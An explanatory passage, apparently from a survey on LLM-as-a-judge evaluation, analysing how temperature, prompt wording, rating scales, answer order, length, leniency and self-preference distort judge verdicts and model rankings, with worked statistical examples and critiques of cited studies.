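A spot check usually tests a judge with one prompt, one rating scale and one run. Someone who repeats the comparison may get different verdicts after rewording the prompt, or even after changing nothing. To measure how much the verdicts vary, researchers keep the answers and the judge fixed and change one thing at a time. Repetition with no changes comes first because it sets the baseline. A new prompt matters only if it changes more verdicts than a second run with the old prompt does.

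### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose a judge is choosing the better of two answers and, at a temperature of 1, gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%. At 0.5, the probability of "A" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the verdict is "A" every time. The judge is no more certain than before, but its verdicts no longer show that the choice was close.

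Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference this small can change which one the model picks. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, one different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

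*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as the judge at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The judge's scores still varied between runs. OpenAI does not promise identical outputs under these settings.

### How often verdicts change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The tasks came from ten categories, including coding, ethics and writing. Both answers in each pair were good, which made this a hard test.

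A question's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The medians were 4% and 6%, because most of the flips came from a few questions. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%, but the two judges had only two of these in common. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14 (the paper's summary table gives 8 and 10). The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. That is lower than the roughly 67% expected from choosing at random among the three possible verdicts, which included a tie, though Yagubyan calls it worse than a coin flip.

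At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the flips may be due to answer order rather than noise. A perfectly repeatable judge that always chose whichever answer came first would have a flip rate near 50%, and one question still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0. For GPT-4o-mini, though, sampling probably explains most of the flips, since four fifths of them disappeared at temperature 0.

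Yagubyan estimates that a benchmark of 100 such questions would contain about 14 wrong outcomes, enough to reverse the ranking of two models up to 10 points apart "with non-trivial probability". This overstates the risk, because flips go in both directions and partly cancel. At the published flip rates for GPT-4o-mini, a model's win rate over 100 questions would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If two models faced the same baseline, noise would reverse their ranking in about one run in a hundred when their true gap was 10 points, and in about one run in four when it was 3 points.

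The same two judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean scores of the two answers in a pair differed on average by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet the judges usually named a winner when they saw the answers side by side. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice makes judges report differences that don't exist.

It is hard to be sure of that. The prompt allowed ties, so the judges did not have to pick a winner. The scores also averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for the better answer to score higher. Single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so after 50 runs noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1, less than either judge showed. The judges may have detected small differences that the ten-point scale could not express. But the 95% margin on one score is about ±1.2 points, so a single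 9 against a single 8 is weak evidence that one answer is better.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each judgement only three times but used far more items. Their judges were three freely downloadable models, run at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, a collection of test sets, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, they compared two conversations. Accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels on SummaC.

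| Judge | Self-agreement on SummaC (alpha) | Self-agreement on MT-Bench (alpha) | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts across repeated runs on that benchmark, despite its position bias. Repeatability must therefore depend heavily on the settings as well as on the model.

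Turning sampling off (temperature 0) made every judge 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier see a trade-off between repeatability and accuracy, but these losses are no more than about the usual variation between runs. The gain from a majority vote is clearer, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen. A judge that writes out its reasoning can reach a verdict through many different chains of reasoning. At temperature 0 it produces only one of them, while a majority vote samples several and takes the verdict that most of them reach.

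For MÖVE, Dalerci and colleagues scored 200 answers per task ten times with the same judge. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. In summarisation, for example, the 39 models' scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so models with neighbouring ranks are only 0.008 apart on average. The noise can easily reorder neighbours, but it will not make a weak model look strong. Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

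### How many repeats are enough

If a judge has two possible verdicts and gives its usual one with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that a majority of $K$ runs (an odd number) gives the usual verdict is

$$\sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{K-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.9, three runs are enough to reach 97%. When $p$ is 0.6, 11 runs reach only 75% and 51 runs reach 93%, so close questions need many more repeats than easy ones.

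Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing small samples from the 50 runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching about 90% took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11 on average. Easy questions reached 95% with three runs, while hard ones had not reached it after 50. The abstract's figure of 15 runs for hard questions is the number needed for 90%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may itself be wrong.

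Repeats are most useful when a decision depends on a single verdict, for example when a developer is deciding whether one answer is safe to release. On a benchmark with hundreds of items, averaging across the items already removes much of the noise from a single run.

### The wording of the prompt

Yagubyan wrote a second prompt that asked for the same decision in different words, then ran both prompts 20 times on ten of the questions. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or 25%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%. Some of the five changes may be noise, because on a close question the most common verdict can change between two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt. The prompts also weren't quite equivalent, since only the second told the judge to think step by step.

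Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran a much larger comparison with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one task, the judges were shown the right answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect. Combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before replying) gave 60 designs, each of which marked every response once.

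Accuracy hardly changed with the prompt, at 96.6% with the shortest and 96.0% with the longest, but the kind of error did. Wrong answers that the judge passed made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call this share the judge's leniency. Because it is a share of the errors and not of all answers, the drop of 28.9 points has a much smaller effect on a candidate's score. The error counts imply that judges with the shortest prompt passed about 1.9 percentage points more answers than judges with the longest. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two close models if one team uses the short prompt and another the long one.

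The long prompt was more detailed, but it also set a stricter standard. It instructed judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail an answer with one critical error even if its result looked plausible.

Lower reasoning effort barely changed accuracy or leniency. This may not hold for grading essays or advice, because a judge that is given the correct answer has less to work out.

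The choice of model mattered most. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed about 6.4 percentage points more of the same answers than GPT-5.6 Terra, although their accuracies were similar, at 94.1% and 95.6%. (The answers came from another Gemini model, so favouritism may have contributed.)

The reference labels for this task came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an answer, their verdict became the label. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and the researchers labeled the other 47 by hand. All designs agreed on 429 answers, so every judge was scored as correct on those, even if they shared a mistake. This much agreement guaranteed an average accuracy above 90%.

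On the 47 answers whose labels the researchers decided, accuracy was only 64%, and the longest prompt lowered leniency by 10 points instead of 29. Much of the 29-point drop therefore comes from answers labeled by the judges' own vote. If the long prompt helped a few judges find a real flaw that the rest had missed, the vote would have counted those few as wrong. The differences in pass rates are firmer evidence because they do not depend on the labels.

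The experiment also didn't measure how often verdicts change when the same judge is rerun with the same prompt and settings. Changing the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts on average. Changing the reasoning effort altered 2.0%, even though it had no significant effect on accuracy or leniency. Without the baseline, a good part of both figures could be random variation between runs.

### Rating scales

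In their other task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked the same ten models to rate about 500 sentences for sentiment (how positive they are) and about 500 others for toxicity. The models used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the models' scores to that range. These labels came from people alone, so this task doesn't have the first task's problem.

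A judge's average rating was usually close to the human average, differing by 0.07 points on sentiment and 0.16 on toxicity when averaged over all the designs. But with the same model and prompt, changing the rating scale moved one judge's average toxicity rating by 0.93 points.

That extreme case depends on the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges' toxicity ratings were 0.31 points away from the human average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read the 0 in the middle as "neutral", although a harmless sentence belongs at −3. Long prompts that explained every value reduced the problem. Without this scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points. The table gives the average shift in a judge's mean rating when only one choice changes.

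| What changes | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the dominant source of variance in both tasks. In the rating task this holds for sentiment, but for toxicity it holds only without the troublesome scale. They also report that a change of model reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of pairs of designs. That figure matches the share of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale (10 of 12) in which at least two models had opposite biases. It cannot be a share of pairs, because among ten models at most 25 of the 45 pairs (56%) can have opposite biases. A group of ten models is more likely to contain such a pair than a group of three prompts, so the figure exaggerates the role of the model.

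Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer rating scales worked better, with an average error per sentence of 0.43 points on the 0–100 scale and 0.51 on the 1–7 scale. Earlier in the year, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had recommended a 0–5 scale in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they differ in level or order. Agreement between the average person and the average model was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

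The studies varied different things. Li and colleagues changed the range of the scale but kept the number of available scores roughly the same, because they allowed fractions on every scale. A judge could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's prompts asked for whole numbers on the scale from 1 to 7, so a judge had only seven possible scores.

This creates a rounding problem, because the average of 10 or 15 people may be 4.4 but the judge has to answer 4 or 5. Even a judge whose unrounded score matched the human average exactly would be off by about 0.25 points on a typical sentence. On the scale from 0 to 100, the error would be less than 0.02. A rough calculation suggests that rounding explains most of the 0.08-point difference between the two scales. The finer scale lets a judge report its scores more precisely, but there is little sign that it improves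 the underlying judgments.

The studies also differed in the scales their human raters used. Raters in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study always used 1 to 7, whereas those in Li and colleagues' study used each of the three scales in turn. A scale could therefore do badly in Li and colleagues' study because it confused the human raters. That may have happened with 0 to 10, where the human raters agreed with each other least and the models agreed with each other most.

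The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is also tiny. When Li and colleagues reran two of the judges at four temperatures, one judge's agreement with people on the same scale changed by as much as 0.08, about six times the gap between the two scales. The best scale also differed by benchmark. It was 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 0 to 10 for MT-Bench. The study used only 25 items from each benchmark, too few to establish which scale is best.

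There is better evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The average correlation was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. Because the judges ran at a temperature of 1, some of this disagreement is random variation between repeat runs, and Haldar and Hockenmaier's results suggest that this variation is large on MT-Bench. Whatever the cause, a score of 4 out of 5 in one paper may not be equivalent to 80 out of 100 in another.

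### Layout and paraphrase

A judge's verdict can also depend on features of the answer that should not matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that tests for this. The software takes answers with known labels and changes their layout with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. It also has a language model paraphrase them, and sends some answers to the judge several times unchanged.

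Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on average, these four judges gave the expected mark. Persuade consists of school essays marked from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply is unsafe.

| Version of the answer | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
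| Unchanged, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| New layout (three kinds) | 35% to 52.5% | 50% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

The top row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting hurt judges' performance more than changes in wording. On the essays, judges did about as badly with unchanged answers as with new layouts, so layout cannot be the main reason for their low scores. Many of the misses probably come from requiring the exact mark on a six-point scale. A judge that gave every version of an essay the same wrong mark would fail every test despite being perfectly stable.

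The HarmBench results fit the conclusion, since all three layout changes scored below plain repetition. On FORTRESS the pattern reversed, and paraphrases caused by far the largest drop. Each test used only about ten items, so none of these differences is certain. Measuring a judge's sensitivity to layout would require comparing its marks for the original and altered answers directly, then subtracting the changes that occur between identical runs.

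### Turning the reply into a number

Parsing can change a score even when the judge's reply stays the same. Dev and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score records of AI agents' actions, but its written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. A program that reads only the score might therefore record the opposite verdict from a person who reads the explanation. They switched to Claude Opus 4.5 for that benchmark because it did not have this problem.

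Scoring software also needs a rule for judge replies it cannot read, such as the 30 out of 210 in Zhu's experiment. Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, should each pass 80% of 200 items. Birch's answers are longer, and the judge sometimes runs out of space before it reaches a verdict, so 14 of the replies about Birch are unreadable, compared with 2 about Alder. If the software counts unreadable replies as failures, Alder gets about 79% and Birch about 74%. If it drops them, both stay near 80%, provided the missing answers are typical. If Birch's longest answers are also its worst, dropping them makes its score too high. Asking the judge again is usually better, and a paper should report how often this was necessary for each model.

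The required output format may also affect a judge's verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their judges reply in JSON, a structured format, and treated "TRUE" and "true" as the same verdict. They cite Tam and colleagues (2024), who found that such formats tend to hurt open-ended reasoning but leave classification unharmed or even improve it. They also cite Jo and colleagues (2025), who found that a different model ranked first when they changed how answers were extracted from reasoning models. Both studies tested models that were answering questions rather than judging them, and direct measurements of the effect on judges seem to be scarce.

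### What repetition can fix

Extra runs reduce noise in the same way as extra items, but they don't change a fixed shift caused by the prompt or scale. For example, with 500 items and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points per score, the noise in the mean would be 0.027 points after one run and 0.008 after ten. The 0.31-point shift that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found on the scale from −3 to 3 would be the same size after ten runs as after one.

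The shift does not affect a ranking if it is the same for every model and all models are judged with the same prompt and scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff could not test whether the shift is the same across models, because all the answers in their marking task came from one model. In Yagubyan's experiment, a new prompt sometimes changed which of two models won a question, so wording can favour one model over another. A team can check for this by ranking the models under several reasonable prompts and repeating each a few times to measure the noise.

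Averaging over prompts or scales helps only when the errors differ from one prompt or scale to another. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged each judge's toxicity ratings over three scales, the bias fell by 25%. When they left out the −3 to 3 scale and averaged the other two, the bias fell by less than 5%, because most of what remained was the judge's own tendency, which was present on every scale.

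## Systematic preferences: position, length, leniency and a judge's own model family

Some of a judge's tendencies persist whatever the prompt or scale. In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing judges. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google cautioned that judges can favour longer answers, react to the order of the options, miss incorrect or unsafe outputs, and score related models more highly. Any of these can distort a ranking if it helps some candidates more than others.

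### Position

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this with eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction better. The verdict changed for 32% of pairs with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and for between 11.7% and 14.7% with several versions of MiniMax, a much stronger one. More accurate judges tended to change their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts across the eight judges.

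A flip rate mixes position bias with noise. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 12 of 100 pairs, choosing whichever answer came first on seven of them and whichever came second on five. The first position then gets 51% of all verdicts, so the judge has little position bias despite its 12% flip rate. Recent judges often have little position bias. Soumik, in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04. But two judges in Norman and colleagues' audit gave one position more than 60% of their verdicts.

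Position bias changes a ranking only if some models appear in the favoured position more often than others. If a judge picks the first answer in 62% of its verdicts and Alder's answer always comes first, Alder will beat an equally good Birch 62% of the time. When every candidate faces the same baseline and always comes second, all of them win less often, but their ranking should stay the same. Randomizing which answer comes first for each item turns the bias into noise.

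The more thorough remedy is to run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. When only one of the two verdicts was a tie, Zheng and colleagues counted the pair as a tie, while *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the other verdict. The table shows how many points Alder would get.

| First order | Reversed order | Zheng and colleagues | Chen, Wei and colleagues | Average of the two verdicts |
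|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder wins | Alder wins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alder wins | Tie | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Alder wins | Birch wins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost and adds little precision. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 500 items by a judge that changes its verdict on 14.7% of pairs when the order is swapped. The standard error of the win rate is about 2.2 percentage points with one random order per item and 2.1 with both orders. Spending the same money on 500 more items instead would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points. Running both orders is still worthwhile when there are no more items to add, when a single verdict matters, or when nobody has measured the judge's position bias.

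The extra ties also pull win rates towards 50%. If Alder wins 70% of the pairs on which the verdict holds, its win rate is 68% with a judge that flips on 12% of pairs and 64% with one that flips on 32%. Win rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when Alder wins the same share of the pairs on which each judge's verdict holds.

### Length and layout

Length bias is a bigger problem for a ranking than position bias because evaluators can randomise the order of answers but not their length. Some models write longer answers than others, so a judge that scores long answers higher favours those models on every item.

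Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto proposed length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval in 2024. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each instruction, it has the form

$$P(\text{candidate beats baseline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \phi\, t)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the candidate's advantage at equal length, $t$ is the difference in length, compressed to the range from −1 to 1, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction with $t$ set to 0. For example, if Birch wins 60% of its comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of that in the regression, 0.11 remains and the corrected win rate is 53%.

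Dubois and colleagues tested this by telling a GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. However, some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs, and the regression can remove credit they deserve.

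Recent audits find less length bias than those from 2023, partly because judges have improved. Norman and colleagues measured almost no length effect in 21 judges and advise against prioritizing it when testing ordinary pairwise prompts. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded versions 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time, so the early concern was partly about weak judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* shows the same pattern in 2026. With a fixed string of harmless filler added, verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax.

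Results also depend on how length preference is measured. Norman and colleagues correlated the verdicts with the difference in length between existing answers, which also differ in quality. In RewardBench, one of their test sets, the designers tried to remove the advantage of long answers and overcorrected. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that the shorter answer is the correct choice in 59.7% of RewardBench pairs. An accurate judge would therefore choose the shorter answer more often than the longer one, which could hide a preference for length.

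Averaging over several judges can also hide opposing preferences. Soumik measured a preference for longer answers in Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash (+0.24 to +0.44) and a weaker preference for shorter ones in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) and GPT-4o (−0.04). When one answer was cut short, though, all five judges picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Length can still affect GPT-4o's verdicts despite its near-zero figure. In a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, described in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), changing the length of answers reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time. Both results can be true if some reversals favour the longer answer and others the shorter one. Some reversals may also be noise.

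A further explanation is that judges favour long answers about as much as people do. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that language-model judges gave longer answers higher marks, but the association practically disappeared once they accounted for human marks on the same answers. This is reassuring if people like long answers because they are better, but less so if padding also sways them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple programs given only surface features of two answers, such as length and layout, predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench.

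Formatting may now be a bigger problem than length. Soumik found a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose, so a model that formats everything gains on every item. Combining several remedies raised agreement with the reference labels by 7.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%, and by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%. Gemini did as well as Claude at about a fifteenth of the price. Soumik concludes that a mid-priced judge with the right remedies can outperform a leading one, but the 1.5-point gap is within the margin of error for a few hundred pairs.

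### Leniency

A judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it fails. A lenient judge has high sensitivity and low specificity.

In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs at high-school level, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. A model's Elo rating did not predict how well it judged.

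When most answers are good, a judge can have high overall accuracy even if it accepts most of the bad ones. For example, if 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% is right 89% of the time.

Leniency also squeezes the scores together near the top. If a candidate's true share of correct answers is $q$, the judge will report a pass rate of

$$q \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - q) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

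If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones, a candidate that answers a fraction $q$ of items correctly has an expected score of 0.75 + 0.21$q$. Expected scores therefore lie between 75% and 96%, and a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.1. Suppose Alder is right on 90% of 366 items and Birch on 80%. If their results are independent, the expected gap between their scores is 3.8 standard errors with perfect marking, but only 1.1 with this judge. Birch would outscore Alder in about one run in seven.

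The order is at least right on average, as long as the judge is equally lenient with every model. But the judge may be more lenient with models whose mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose it passes 65% of Alder's wrong answers and 85% of Birch's, which sound more convincing. If Alder is right on 80% of items and Birch on 70%, Alder scores 90% and Birch 93%, which puts the weaker model first.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that judges also missed faults in a different task. Researchers made small edits to scientific claims, such as turning a statement about one river basin into one about all basins. Human annotators confirmed which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. Seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim's meaning. They were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases than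 when it was stated more confidently. A candidate that habitually overstates its results would therefore lose few marks for it.

Giving the judge a worked solution, when one exists, reduces leniency, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' small maths test. Having more judges vote helps only modestly, because the majority still misses any fault that most judges miss. In the Singapore study, the largest error in a candidate's score was 17.6 percentage points without voting and 14.8 with a majority vote of the 14 judges.

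AICET therefore rejected an answer if at least four of the 14 judges objected, which cut the largest error to 2.8 points. This rule catches more bad answers than a majority vote does. If each judge independently caught a quarter of the bad answers, a strict majority would object to about 1% of them, while at least four judges would object to about 48%. False alarms stay rare because the judges seldom reject good answers. Real judges do not err independently, and the right number of objections to require will differ for other judges and tasks. A statistical correction based on human labels for five of the candidate models did best, with a largest error of 1.2 points, but the labelling took about 200 hours.

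### Preference for a judge's own answers

Developers often choose the strongest available model as the judge, and that model is often a candidate as well. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from others' better than chance. When the researchers trained models to do this better, the models' preference for their own texts grew in proportion.

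More recently, Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, compared judges with human voters and reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This figure is relative, so if voters chose a model's reply in 40% of comparisons, the same model as judge would choose it in 68%.

A strong judge may be right to prefer its own answers, and may detect merits that voters miss. To test this, researchers need an independent measure of which answer is better.

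Chen, Wei and colleagues used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The analysis focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

The objection was largely right. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 on the three sets of tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

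Together these figures imply that Qwen's own answer was the wrong one in only about 4% of the decisive maths pairs, because most of its opponents were much weaker. Against an equally good model, its answer would be wrong in half of them. If it still chose its own answer in 86% of those cases, it would award itself about 93% of the decisive pairs, although its answer would be correct in only 50%. An undeserved preference may therefore do much more harm when two models are close in quality than when one is much stronger.

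A judge may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it favours its own work, or because a model that could not solve the problem also cannot recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, authorship did not affect its verdict.

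They repeated four earlier experiments with this control, using 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. The table gives some of their results for large models. The last column shows the self-preference that remains after subtracting the judge's preference for other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | Task | Cases | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
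|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The larger Qwen models keep a clear bias on several tasks, although the number of cases is small. For many other judges, the apparent bias disappears or reverses.

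A ranking can still favour the judge's own model, even if the judge has no preference for its own writing. All of a judge's own mistakes are on questions that it got wrong, whereas only some of another model's mistakes are. Suppose Alder is the judge, Alder and Birch each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and ten of each model's mistakes are on the same questions. Alder passes every correct answer, 80% of wrong answers to questions it got wrong itself, and 20% of wrong answers to the rest. It will then score itself 96 and Birch 90. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used removes this advantage from the estimate of bias, but the advantage would remain in the ranking. Models that share the judge's misunderstandings would benefit too.

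**Open-ended answers.** Most benchmarks that need a judge have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human marks as the measure of quality. Trained annotators and nine language models marked 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The core of their regression is

$$\text{judge's mark} = \delta + \beta \times \text{human mark} + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

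$\delta$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta$ is how closely its marks follow the human ones. $\gamma$ is the extra credit for its own answers, and $\lambda$ is the extra credit for answers from other models by the same developer. In the paper's illustration, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, so an answer that people mark at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it did not.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, and judges from both families also favoured other models in their own family. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The bias was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could determine which of them ranked first.

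The main weakness is in the human marks, for which Krippendorff's alpha between annotators averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers got high marks. If the human marks are noisy, the regression underestimates how much of a high score reflects quality, and a model that writes better answers than the rest can seem to favour itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human marks with those of judges from other model families, which makes noise in the human marks less likely to be the whole explanation.

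**A test without human labels.** Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average marks were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders, and only choices that were the same both times counted. From the rate at which a model picked its own answer, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer when neither was its own.

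Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own least, choosing them 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of zero, but only because it almost never gave the same verdict in both answer orders.

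Some of these biases may be real differences in quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's marks for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin within which two answers count as equally good. Human experts checked deliberately difficult cases and agreed with 79.8% of the classifications of pairs as equal or unequal.

The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say that it does. It counts every pair of other models' answers from both sides, so it always equals half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever styles the judge prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses them itself will still appear to favour its own answers. The figures are therefore poor evidence that models recognise their own work, but they remain useful for rankings, because the candidate gains the same advantage whether the judge recognises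 its own work or only prefers the style.

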